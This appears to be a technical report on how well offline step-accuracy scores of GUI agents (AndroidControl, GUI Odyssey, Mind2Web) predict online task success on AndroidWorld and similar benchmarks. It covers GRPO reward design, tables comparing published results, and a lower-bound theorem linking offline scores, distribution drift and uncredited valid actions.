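# Predicting the online task success of GUI agents from offline scores in reinforcement learning

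## How GUI agents are trained and scored

A GUI agent is a model that operates a phone, website or computer through its graphical user interface (GUI). It receives a screenshot, issues one action, such as a tap, a swipe or a typed phrase, and then receives the next screenshot. This repeats until the agent signals that the task is complete or reaches a step limit. Typical tasks range from switching on Wi-Fi to comparing prices across several shopping apps.

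Researchers measure GUI agents in two ways. The online success rate is the share of whole tasks that an agent completes in a running environment, which is what users care about. The offline score, also known as step accuracy or step success rate, is the share of recorded steps at which the agent's action matches the demonstrated action, the single action a human took at that screen. An offline test needs only a file of recordings, while an online test needs working devices or websites. Developers therefore rely on offline scores during development, and many also train their agents to maximise the same kind of match. If the offline score predicts the online success rate poorly, a developer may spend weeks raising it without helping the agent complete more tasks.

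### One task, two scores

The terms used to describe GUI agents come from older work on intelligent agents. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a device whose state at each moment includes every running process, and an agent that receives only a partial observation of that state, usually a screenshot. A policy gives the probability of each possible action for a given instruction and observation. The sequence of observations and actions is a trajectory. Because one screenshot rarely shows what has already happened, most agents also receive a history of their earlier steps.

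*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2025) is a test environment with tasks such as creating an event in the app Simple Calendar Pro with a given date, hour, title, description and duration. Suppose the event is a "Budget review meeting" at 14:00 on 20 October 2023, and the agent has just opened the app. The agent receives the instruction, a screenshot of the calendar and a one-line history. It first writes out its reasoning that the calendar is open, no event form is visible and the plus button should lead to one. It then gives its action in a fixed format, here a click with the coordinates of the plus button. In the format that *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) uses for its family of small agents, each action also comes with a short description, which is added to the history for the next step.

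Offline scoring requires a recording of someone doing the task. *Agent-Initiated Interaction in Phone UI Automation* (2025) lists the contents of each recorded step in AndroidControl, a large dataset of phone tasks: a screenshot, a machine-readable list of the elements on the screen, the position of the touch or swipe, any typed text, and a description of the action in words. A recording of the calendar task might have ten steps. The person opens the app, taps the plus button, chooses "Event" from a menu, types the title, types the description, sets the date and times with three taps, and saves. The tenth step signals that the task is complete. Annotators did not record this signal; Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024), who created AndroidControl and described it in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, added it to every demonstration for training. The test gives the agent each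 of the ten recorded screens in turn, along with the person's earlier actions, and compares its answer with the demonstrated action. The agent's answers are never carried out, so if it gets step two wrong, step three still presents the screen that the person reached.

In online evaluation, the agent's actions determine which screen it sees next. AndroidWorld checks the state of the device after the attempt, which for many apps means reading their databases. For example, an attempt to create a calendar event succeeds if the requested event exists, whatever steps the agent took.

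The two methods can rank agents in opposite order. Suppose tapping the day opens the same form as the plus button. One agent taps the day and fills in the description before the title. It matches eight of the ten recorded steps, so it scores 80% offline, and it creates the right event. Another agent matches nine steps but picks 4:00 where the person picked 14:00. It scores 90% offline but fails the task unless it notices and corrects the hour. Li and colleagues acknowledge as a known issue that offline evaluation gives no credit for alternative routes or for the ability to correct a mistake.

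Unlike the example, published comparisons usually take the offline score from one set of tasks and the online success rate from another, so differences in apps and difficulty also contribute to the gap between the two.

A rough conversion from step accuracy to task success assumes that steps succeed independently and that agents cannot recover from mistakes. An agent that gets each step right with probability $p$ then completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At 95% step accuracy, it would complete 77% of five-step tasks and 46% of fifteen-step tasks. Li and colleagues use the same formula to show that completing 95% of five-step tasks requires 99% step accuracy. They call the assumption conservative because real agents can sometimes recover. In the formula, $p$ is the probability of a *valid* action, which the rate of matching the demonstrated action only approximates.

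### Imitation, then reinforcement learning

Training usually starts from a general vision-language model, which can already read screenshots and write text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then teaches it to imitate the recorded steps. If $x$ is the input at one step (instruction, history and screenshot) and $y$ is the desired output, SFT adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

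where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to that output. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, so the loss falls as the model comes to reproduce the recording. Here $y$ consists of reasoning followed by the action. The human demonstrations seldom include detailed reasoning, and Yang and colleagues had another language model write it in afterwards, at an average of 210 tokens (word fragments) per step. Their SFT data comprise 81,000 steps.

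Reinforcement learning follows. In general terms, the model tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The version common in this field is GRPO, which compares several answers to the same input with one another. For each recorded screen the current model samples a group of actions, eight in Yang and colleagues' runs, and a program scores every one of them against the demonstrated action. Their training reward is

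$$r = 0.1\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.9\, (r_{\text{type}} \cdot r_{\text{text}} \cdot r_{\text{click}}).$$

Each term is 1 or 0:

- $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the program can parse the output.
- $r_{\text{type}}$ is 1 if the kind of action (click, type, swipe and so on) agrees with the demonstration.
- $r_{\text{text}}$ is 1 if the typed words overlap sufficiently with the recorded ones, with an F1 score above 0.5. F1 combines the share of the agent's words that are in the recording with the share of the recorded words that the agent typed.
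- $r_{\text{click}}$ is 1 if the click falls inside the box around the target element.

Because the last three terms multiply, failing any one of them reduces the reward to the 0.1 for format. The text rule is lenient. If an agent types "Budget review session" instead of "Budget review meeting", two of the three words match, so the F1 is 0.67 and the agent earns the full reward, even though it has created an event with the wrong title.

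GRPO next turns rewards into advantages, which state how much better or worse an action did than its group:

$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma + \delta},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take the calendar screen on which the person tapped the plus button. Of eight sampled actions, three hit the button, two tap on the day (which would also have worked) and three tap on something useless. All eight are well formed.

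| Sampled action | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap on the plus button | 3 | 1.0 | +1.29 |
| Tap on the day | 2 | 0.1 | −0.77 |
| Tap on something useless | 3 | 0.1 | −0.77 |

The mean reward is 0.4375 and the standard deviation is 0.436, which gives the advantages in the last column. Training makes the model more likely to hit the plus button and less likely to do anything else, including the valid alternative. Yang and colleagues call this condition partial verifiability, meaning that a mismatch does not prove an action wrong, although a match proves it right. An action's advantage also depends on the rewards of the other seven actions. If only one of the eight had hit the button, its advantage would have been +2.65. If all eight or none had hit it, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from that screen.

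The full objective, which GRPO maximises, adds two brakes:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} \min\left(\rho_k \hat{A}_k,\ \text{clip}(\rho_k, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_k\right) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right].$$

$G$ is the size of the group, and $\rho_k$ is the probability of action $k$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The clipping removes the incentive to move that ratio further than $\epsilon$ in the rewarded direction within one update. It does not prevent many small updates from adding up to a large change. The KL penalty addresses that. It measures how far the action probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, for instance the model as it stood after SFT:

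$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}.$$

Suppose the reference model taps the plus button with probability 60%, the day with 30% and anything else with 10%. The penalty term is about 0.03 if reinforcement learning shifts these probabilities to 70%, 25% and 5%, and 0.24 if it shifts them to 90%, 5% and 5%. The coefficient $\beta$ weights this term, and Yang and colleagues use small values, 0.005 for their 7-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for the others. Many recent recipes set $\beta$ to zero, but Yang and colleagues kept the penalty because their evaluation scores fell without it.

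### Offline and online training

"Offline" and "online" have different meanings when they describe training. In offline training, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and its actions are never executed. In online training, it acts in a live environment and learns from the results. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, describe the usual online reward as 1 on completion of the task and 0 at every earlier step, over trajectories of 50 to 200 steps, which makes it hard to tell which step deserves the credit. In semi-online training, the agent works through a recorded task, but its history consists of its own earlier outputs.

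Researchers can evaluate an agent offline or online regardless of how it was trained. Yang and colleagues train entirely offline and evaluate both offline and online. Their training is offline because the screens come from recordings, which the model's sampled actions never change. It can be mistaken for live practice because GRPO samples new actions from the current model at every update.

### The tests

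Much of the evidence on how offline and online scores relate comes from six benchmarks. For AndroidControl, 20 annotators carried out tasks on physical phones over a year, choosing the tasks themselves. Each demonstration has a high-level instruction, such as setting an alarm for Saturday mornings at six, and a low-level instruction for every step, such as setting the hours to 6. Papers report separate scores for the two kinds of instruction. The best model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned reached 71.5% with high-level instructions and 86.6% with low-level ones, on a sample of steps similar to its training data. The agent has to work out what to do next only when it is given high-level instructions, so the high-level score is the more natural candidate for predicting online success.

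*GUI Odyssey* (Lu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) covers tasks that span several apps and take almost three times as many steps. Multimodal-Mind2Web adds screenshots to Mind2Web, a dataset of demonstrations on real websites that tests agents on new tasks, websites and domains.

| Test | Evaluation | Size | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl | Offline, phone | 15,283 demonstrations in 833 apps, 5.5 steps on average; test splits of 3,475 to 4,464 steps | Correct action type, target and text at one step; some equivalent actions also count |
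| GUI Odyssey | Offline, phone and tablet | 7,735 demonstrations in 201 apps, 15.4 steps on average | Match with the recorded action at one step |
| Multimodal-Mind2Web | Offline, web | Source dataset: 2,350 demonstrations on 137 websites, 7.3 steps on average | Correct action type, target and text at one step |
| AndroidWorld | Online, phone | 116 tasks in 20 apps | Device in the required state at the end |
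| WebArena-Lite-v2 | Online, locally hosted websites | 154 tasks on five sites | Programmed checks, for example on web addresses and text |
| Online-Mind2Web | Online, live websites | 300 tasks | A judge model rates the attempt a success |

Papers that report results on the same offline benchmark can use different data and scoring rules. *Towards Omni-dimensional GUI Agent Navigation with Masked Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses an enlarged GUI Odyssey with 8,334 demonstrations in 212 apps and requires an exact match, whereas *SE-GA* (2026) uses 500 random demonstrations from the older version. For Mind2Web, *Guiding VLM Agents with Process Rewards at Inference Time for GUI Navigation* (2025) samples 80 tasks from each of the three test sets. Yang and colleagues corrected wrong labels in AndroidControl and rewrote the symbolic action histories of Multimodal-Mind2Web in natural language.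 Their AndroidControl-v2 has only 398 samples. They report both Pass@1, the score for a single answer, and Pass@4, which credits a step if any of four answers is correct. Offline scores from different papers are therefore often not comparable, so a study of how offline scores relate to online success needs one protocol for all its models.

Online tests are also slow, and their scores depend on how the test is set up. Rawles and colleagues typically allow an agent twice the number of steps that a human needed, while Yang and colleagues stop at 20 steps on AndroidWorld, 15 on WebArena-Lite-v2 and 30 on Online-Mind2Web. A tighter limit turns some slow successes into failures. AndroidWorld also fills in each task with random dates, names and amounts, so the same agent can score differently from one run to the next. The agent that Rawles and colleagues built took 3.9 minutes per task on average,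 so running all 116 tasks once on a single device would take about seven and a half hours. A developer who wants to compare thirty saved copies of a model therefore has good reason to look for a substitute for online testing.

### What a predictor is for

Predictability here means how well offline scores rank a set of models by online success, select among them or forecast their online success rates. Three statistics summarise it. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the paired offline and online scores follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 for no linear relation and −1 for a perfect falling line. Spearman's correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so only the order matters. R squared is the share of variation in online success that the best-fitting line accounts for. With a single predictor, it equals the square of Pearson's correlation.

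Suppose four models score 40, 50, 60 and 70% offline and 5, 10, 20 and 45% online. Both scores rank the models in the same order, so Spearman's correlation is 1. Pearson's correlation is 0.94 rather than 1 because online success rises slowly at first and then steeply, and R squared is 0.89. Despite these high values, the fitted line predicts 26.5% online success for the third model, which completes only 20% of its tasks.

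Whether an error of that size matters depends on the use. Ranking models requires only the right order. Choosing a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, also depends on order, but the candidates are similar and their offline scores may differ by only a point or two. A strong correlation across very different models doesn't guarantee the right order among scores that close. Detecting a collapse is less demanding in one way, because the offline score only has to drop visibly when online success does, without raising too many false alarms. Forecasting a success rate, such as whether an agent will complete 30% or 45% of its tasks, is the hardest of the four uses because the fitted line must hold for a model that wasn't used to fit it.

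A high R squared does not guarantee that last condition. Li and colleagues fitted a line to offline step accuracy for high-level instructions against the logarithm of the number of training demonstrations. On test tasks like those in training, the R squared was 0.999, and they estimated by extending the line that accuracy would reach 95% with a million demonstrations. On unfamiliar apps and tasks, the R squared was still 0.986, but the line was flatter and the estimate rose to 60 million demonstrations.

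## How far offline scores and online success have come apart

### Similar offline scores, different online results

*UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports offline and online scores for several open agents with seven or eight billion parameters. The offline score is step accuracy on AndroidControl with high-level instructions, and the online score is the success rate on AndroidWorld.

| Agent | Offline score (%) | Online success rate (%) |
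|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 29.8 | 12.1 |
| OS-Genesis-7B | 44.4 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.7 | 22.0, or 14.9 with another prompt |
| UI-S1-7B | 68.2 | 34.0 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 69.2 | 16.4 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 72.5 | 33.0 |

Offline scores and online success are related. OS-Atlas-7B ranks last on both, and the two agents that complete the most tasks online are among the top three offline. AgentCPM-GUI-8B is an exception. It scores one point higher offline than UI-S1-7B, which Lu and colleagues trained themselves, but completes fewer than half as many tasks online. It completes no more tasks than OS-Genesis-7B, which scores 25 points lower offline.

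Some of these numbers are uncertain. The online success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model from which Lu and colleagues trained UI-S1-7B, depends heavily on the prompt, so the gain from their training is either 12 or 19 points. The offline figure for OS-Atlas is even less certain. *UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists a version of OS-Atlas at 71.2% on AndroidControl with high-level instructions, 41 points above that figure, presumably because the version or the test setting differs. With the higher score, OS-Atlas would be among the leaders offline but still last online.

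GPT-4o departs from the pattern in the other direction. Lu and colleagues list it at 20.8% offline and 34.5% online, the highest online success rate in the table. But the two scores come from quite different setups. Offline, its accuracy at locating the target was zero, whereas online it received screenshots with labeled elements, so it did not have to find coordinates.

Online success rates are now much higher. In *PACT*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) list published AndroidWorld results of 66.4% for GUI-Owl-7B and 67.7% for Step-GUI-8B, and report 69.0% for their own 9-billion-parameter agent. Their results can't extend the comparison because their main offline measure is whether an action carries out the plan the model has just stated, not whether it matches the demonstration. In *Imagine to Act*, Ning, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide new pairs of offline and online scores for 14 models,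 which they ran on AndroidWorld and on a curated version of AndroidControl with hard and easy settings. The next table uses the hard setting and covers the eleven models they did not train themselves.

| Model | Offline score, curated AndroidControl (%) | Online success rate, AndroidWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 30.3 | 29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.6 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 38.3 | 22.6 |
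| MiniMax-M3 | 41.6 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.0 | 34.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 46.5 | 32.2 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 52.6 | 23.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 53.7 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 57.1 | 30.2 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 57.7 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.6 | 39.4 |

Spearman's correlation between the two columns is only 0.30. Much of the disagreement comes from GUI-Owl-1.5-4B, which ranks second offline and last online. Without it, the correlation is 0.61. There is good reason to doubt the model's 8% online success rate, because *AndroidFlux* (2026) reports two measurements of the same model on the same 116 tasks, with 74 and 82 successes (64% and 71%). An online success rate depends on the prompt and test software as well as the model, so a poor fit between them can make the offline score look like a poor predictor.

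### What a step score implies for whole tasks

Some gap between the columns would remain even if both measurements were perfect, because mistakes compound over the steps of a task. An agent with an offline score of 68%, about that of UI-S1-7B, would complete $0.68^5$, or about 15%, of five-step tasks if any single mismatch made it fail the task.

The figure changes quickly once the agent can retry. Let $r$ be the probability that a mistake leaves the agent able to try the same step once more. The earlier formula $p^n$ then becomes

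$$P(\text{task completed}) = \left(p + (1-p)\,r\,p\right)^n.$$

With $p = 0.68$ and $n = 5$, the agent completes 31% of tasks if half of its mistakes allow a second try, and 58% if all of them do. More retries raise the figure further. Under AndroidWorld's usual step limit, the agent would have ten steps to get five right. If a mistake only uses up a step, the agent succeeds 94% of the time. The same offline score is therefore compatible with anything from 15% to 94% of tasks, depending on how often the agent can undo its mistakes, which an offline test cannot measure.

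Real agents can recover from errors, though not always. In one *AndroidFlux* experiment, agents took over at the point of a recorded first error in each of 80 AndroidWorld tasks. Mobile-Agent-v3-7B completed 31 of them, against 47 when it started the same tasks from scratch. MobileRun, a stronger system that uses a Gemini Flash model, completed 54, against 63 from scratch. Errors clearly caused these systems to fail some tasks, but the assumption that an error always leads to failure is far too strict for them.

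Zeng and colleagues in effect tested the same arithmetic on popular Chinese phone apps. Their offline test has 109 tasks with 545 steps in total, an average of five per task, and it counts a task as successful only if every step matches. The offline task success rate should therefore be close to the step score raised to the fifth power.

| Agent | Step score (%) | Fifth power (%) | Offline task success (%) | Online success rate (%) |
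|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 75.1 | 23.9 | 22.4 | – |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4 | 27.8 | 29.3 | 38.9 |
| UI-TARS-72B | 80.5 | 33.8 | 32.8 | – |
| UItron-7B | 82.7 | 38.7 | 40.5 | 44.4 |
| UItron-72B | 84.1 | 42.1 | 47.4 | 54.1 |

Compounding accounts for the results to within two points for four of the five agents. It also explains why agents that differ by nine points per step differ by 25 points per task.

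The online success rate is higher than the offline task success rate in all three pairs. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to agents being able to return to an earlier screen online and correct a wrong step. Part of the difference may also arise because offline step matching counts valid actions as wrong if they are not in the recording. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) criticizes step matching on both points.

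The size of the difference is uncertain. The online test covers only 86 of the tasks because Zeng and colleagues dropped those they could not run reliably, for example due to problems with automatic login. The remaining tasks may be easier. GPT-4o, rather than a program, judged whether the agent had succeeded. In the two UItron rows, the offline and online scores also come from different weights, since Zeng and colleagues used a version with additional reinforcement learning for the online tests. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which rose by almost ten points, is therefore the fairest comparison of the three.

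### A web agent that failed offline and succeeded online

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger difference in the same direction. The models are now old, but the design is still useful because the offline and online tests use essentially the same 90 tasks from Mind2Web. Zheng and colleagues only updated details such as flight dates and replaced tasks that website changes had made impossible.

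The SeeAct agent uses GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, to look at a screenshot of a web page and describe the next action in words. In one variant, the model then picks the element to act on from a list of candidates. In another, a person identifies the element the model meant, which removes errors in locating it. During the online test, a person watched the agent work on live websites, stopped harmful actions and decided whether it had completed the task.

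| Agent | Offline, every step matches (%) | Offline, one mismatch allowed (%) | Online success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 4.4 | 24.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1 | 12.2 | 13.3 |
| SeeAct, model picks the element | 3.3 | 12.2 | 37.8 |
| SeeAct, person identifies the element | 13.3 | 27.8 | 51.1 |

When SeeAct picked elements itself, it completed 34 of the 90 tasks online but matched the whole recording offline in only three. Allowing one mismatch per task raises the offline count to 11. A human judge may be more lenient than a program, but that probably explains at most a small part of such a large difference. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to tasks that allow more than one plan.

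A more lenient scoring rule does not close the gap between offline scores and online success. With one mismatch allowed, FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller text model fine-tuned on Mind2Web, passes 22 tasks offline but completes only 8 online. The same rule is too strict for SeeAct and underestimates its online success.

The ranking of agents also changes online. FLAN-T5-XL completes fewer than a quarter as many tasks online as SeeAct, even though its step score is higher on all three Mind2Web test sets: 53.5% against 40.2% on new tasks, 41.1% against 32.4% on new websites, and 38.9% against 36.8% on new domains.

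### Training that moves the two scores apart

Comparing one model before and after training removes some of the differences in size, training data and prompts that affect comparisons across models. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on recorded steps, always giving it the demonstrator's history, and tested it on two offline benchmarks and four online ones. The online ones include AITW-Gen and AITW-Web, which have 300 and 150 phone tasks derived from the Android in the Wild dataset, and MiniWob++, which has 92 exercises on small, simplified web pages.

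| Test | Evaluation | Before (%) | After offline reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl, high-level | Offline | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| GUI Odyssey | Offline | 52.4 | 48.7 |
| AndroidWorld | Online | 14.9 | 15.7 |
| AITW-Gen | Online | 50.5 | 54.6 |
| AITW-Web | Online | 28.8 | 19.8 |
| MiniWob++ | Online | 54.0 | 53.3 |

The agent gained more than six points on AndroidControl but completed only about one more task on AndroidWorld. On AITW-Web, it completed 13 or 14 fewer of the 150 tasks. If the two results were independent samples, chance would produce a difference that large about once in fifteen comparisons, so the drop is suggestive but not conclusive. On AITW-Gen, the agent completed about 12 more tasks. The run is stronger evidence that the offline gain did not carry over to online tasks than that training made the agent worse overall.

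Reinforcement learning lowered the GUI Odyssey score while raising the AndroidControl score, so whether the model appeared to improve offline depended on the benchmark. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data raised the AndroidControl score by only 3.4 points, about half as much as reinforcement learning did, but it raised AndroidWorld success by 6.8 points.

In one failure that Lu and colleagues describe, the agent trained by offline reinforcement learning had to open an image of a receipt and copy its transactions into a file in another app. It reasoned that it should move to the next app, but then ended the task.

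Ning and colleagues found a sharper divergence between offline and online results, though they used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. They trained an image-editing model to draw the screen that would follow an action, used it to generate artificial demonstrations, and fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3-VL on them. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on the hard setting of the curated AndroidControl fell from 57.1% to 44.2%, while its AndroidWorld success rate rose from 30.2% to 39.4%. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 3.7 points offline and gained 4.5 online. A developer who kept only models that improved on the hard setting would have discarded both.

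The easy-setting score would not have reliably predicted online success either. It rose for these two models, but for the 2-billion-parameter model it fell from 72.1% to 61.1% while AndroidWorld success rose by nine points. At every model size, online success and one offline score improved while the other offline score got worse.

Offline and online scores can also rise together. *GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) left the weights of UI-TARS-1.5-7B unchanged and added a second model as a verifier. At each step the agent proposes several actions, the verifier scores them, and the agent carries out the best one. The share of steps with the right kind of action on AndroidControl rose from 77.4% to 81.7%, and AndroidWorld success rose from 32.8% to 37.9%, a gain of about six tasks. The verifier had learned from human judgements of whether an action was correct, drawn equally from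 AndroidControl and AndroidWorld, so the improvement did not come simply from training it to match demonstrations.

The offline score on a desktop benchmark described in *OpenCUA* (2025) follows online success more closely. The benchmark has 100 tasks, and its creators reviewed each one by hand, removed redundant actions and listed several acceptable actions per step. Across the models they tested, online success rises with the offline step score along a power law. The online tests allow only 15 steps, and *OpenCUA* presents this low limit as a condition for the correlation, since agents with more steps have more chances to recover from mistakes.

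## The view that offline scores are reliable while the agent stays close to its demonstrations

Offline scores track online success for some groups of models but not others, and Yang and colleagues offer a theory of why. In their account, the relationship depends on how far the agent strays from the situations in the recordings and how often it takes a valid action that the recordings do not credit. Reinforcement learning can change both without changing the offline score. They propose what they call conservative training, in which a KL penalty keeps the agent near the model it started from. They claim only that a gain in the offline score is more likely to reflect a gain in online success if the agent has not drifted far.

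### A reward that credits one valid action

The theory treats a task as a series of at most $H$ decisions. At each decision the agent is in a state $s$, which comprises the instruction and the history of earlier actions as well as the current screen. A set of actions $\mathcal{A}^*(s)$ is valid in that state, meaning that each of them correctly advances the task. The recording contains one member of the set, the demonstrated action $\tilde{a}(s)$. The reward for an action $a$ is

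$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \mathbf{1}\{a = \tilde{a}(s)\},$$

which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is partial verifiability in formal terms: only a reward of 1 is conclusive. Even that is an idealisation, since annotators sometimes record a wrong action and the text rule in the actual training reward is lenient.

An offline score can therefore rise while the agent gets worse. Suppose a task has five steps, any wrong action makes the agent fail, and training changes the agent's action probabilities in the same way at every step.

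| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated action | 60% | 70% |
| Other valid actions | 30% | 0% |
| Wrong actions | 10% | 30% |
| Offline score | 60% | 70% |
| Chance that all five steps are valid | 59% | 17% |

The offline score rises by ten points because it counts only the first row. But the share of the agent's actions that are valid falls from 90% to 70%, so the chance of five valid actions in a row falls from $0.9^5$ (about 59%) to $0.7^5$ (about 17%).

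Yang and colleagues give a one-step example with a starker contrast. One policy chooses the demonstrated action with probability 0.2, a valid alternative with 0.7 and a wrong action with 0.1. Another has probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The second policy has twice the offline score, but its chance of success is 0.5 instead of 0.9. Yang and colleagues add that even if a large share of valid actions went uncredited, the offline score would still rank policies correctly as long as that share were the same for all of them, because it would understate them equally. However, the share can change without being noticed, and the ranking may then be wrong.

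Neither example explains how training would cause such a shift. If a model could adjust its preference for each action at one screen separately, plain gradient ascent on the matching reward would not produce the change in the table. From the table's starting point, it would lower the probabilities of both the valid alternatives and the wrong actions. From the starting point in Yang and colleagues' example, it would raise the probability of the wrong action, because lowering that of a dominant alternative frees probability for the other actions. At first, however, the wrong action would gain only about a tenth as much as the demonstrated action. A larger rise would need another cause, such as updates on other screens, which can affect this one because the same network handles them all. The examples prove that the offline score can conceal a decline, but experiments are needed to find out how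 often it does.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem turns the two quantities into a lower bound on online success. It uses the following symbols for an agent with policy $\pi$:

- $J(\pi)$ is the probability that the agent completes the task online.
- $H$ is the maximum number of steps.
- $M(\pi)$ is the offline score, the average probability that the agent gives to the demonstrated action in the recorded states.
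- $\bar{\eta}_\pi$ is the off-demonstration validity, the average probability in the recorded states that the agent takes a valid action other than the demonstrated one.
- $C(\pi)$ is the occupancy mismatch. If $d_{\pi,t}(s)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$, and $d_\mu(s)$ is the share of that state in the recorded data, then $C(\pi)$ is the largest value of $d_{\pi,t}(s)/d_\mu(s)$ over all steps and recorded states.

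For example, if a permissions dialog makes up 2% of the recorded states and the agent faces it with probability 6% at some step, the ratio for that state is 3, so $C$ is at least 3.

The theorem needs two assumptions. An agent that fails must have taken at least one invalid action, and every state that the agent can reach must occur in the recorded data. Under these assumptions,

$$J(\pi) \;\geq\; 1 - H\, C(\pi)\,\bigl(1 - M(\pi) - \bar{\eta}_\pi\bigr).$$

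The proof has four steps.

1. Let $E_t$ be the event that the agent's action at step $t$ is invalid. Failure requires at least one such event, and the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). Hence
$$1 - J(\pi) \leq \sum_{t=1}^{H} \Pr(E_t).$$

2. Write $f(s)$ for the probability that the agent acts invalidly in state $s$. The probability of $E_t$ is the average of $f$ over the states the agent visits at step $t$. Multiplying and dividing by the recorded share of each state turns this into an average over the recorded data:
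$$\Pr(E_t) = \sum_s d_{\pi,t}(s)\, f(s) = \sum_s d_\mu(s)\, \frac{d_{\pi,t}(s)}{d_\mu(s)}\, f(s) \leq C(\pi) \sum_s d_\mu(s)\, f(s).$$
The division is possible only because every visited state occurs in the data.

3. A valid action is either the demonstrated one or another valid one. Averaged over the recorded states, the probability of a valid action is therefore $M(\pi) + \bar{\eta}_\pi$, and the average of $f$ is $1 - M(\pi) - \bar{\eta}_\pi$.

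4. Each of the $H$ terms in the first step is thus at most $C(\pi)(1 - M(\pi) - \bar{\eta}_\pi)$. Adding them up and rearranging gives the theorem.

The next table gives the bound for some possible values. It sets $C$ to 1 for the agent in the five-step example, as if the agent met each situation exactly as often as it appears in the recordings.

| Agent | $H$ | $C$ | $M$ | $\bar{\eta}$ | Invalid actions | Lower bound on $J$ |
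|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-step example, before training | 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Five-step example, after training | 5 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| More accurate agent with some drift | 5 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| The same agent on longer tasks | 20 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | −0.20 |

In the first row the true chance of success is 0.59, so the bound is fairly close. In the second row the chance is 0.17, and the bound of −0.50 is uninformative because a probability cannot be negative. The bound falls when the agent gets worse, but only because the calculation includes $\bar{\eta}$, and an offline test provides only $M$.

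### How a KL penalty is meant to help

The idea of keeping a learner near its data is older than GUI agents. Hu and colleagues describe two offline reinforcement learning methods that do this through estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimates for actions missing from the dataset, and implicit Q-learning avoids making estimates for those actions at all. Both methods guard against overrating actions whose results the learner has never seen. A KL penalty instead restrains the action probabilities directly, whether or not the new behaviour is good.

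Yang and colleagues derive two bounds by assuming that, in every state, the KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy is at most $\varepsilon$. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any set of actions in a given state then differs between the two policies by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$, which is about 12 percentage points when $\varepsilon = 0.03$.

The first bound concerns occupancy mismatch. A small change in the action probabilities slightly changes where the agent is at the next step, and these changes add up. The sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' state probabilities grows by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ per step. To convert this into a limit on $C$, which is a ratio, Yang and colleagues divide by $\rho$, the share of the rarest state in the recorded data:

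$$C(\pi) \leq C(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{H\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{\rho}.$$

The second bound concerns off-demonstration validity. Let $\delta(s)$ be an upper limit on the probability that the reference policy departs from the demonstrated action in state $s$, and $\bar{\delta}$ its average over the recorded states. Then

$$\bar{\eta}_\pi \leq \bar{\delta} + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}.$$

If the reference model departs from the demonstration 10% of the time and $\varepsilon$ is 0.03, at most 22% of the trained model's actions are valid but uncredited. The offline score therefore understates the true share of valid actions by at most 22 percentage points. This upper limit on $\bar{\eta}$ does not make the agent better, and in the theorem a lower $\bar{\eta}$ weakens the guarantee.

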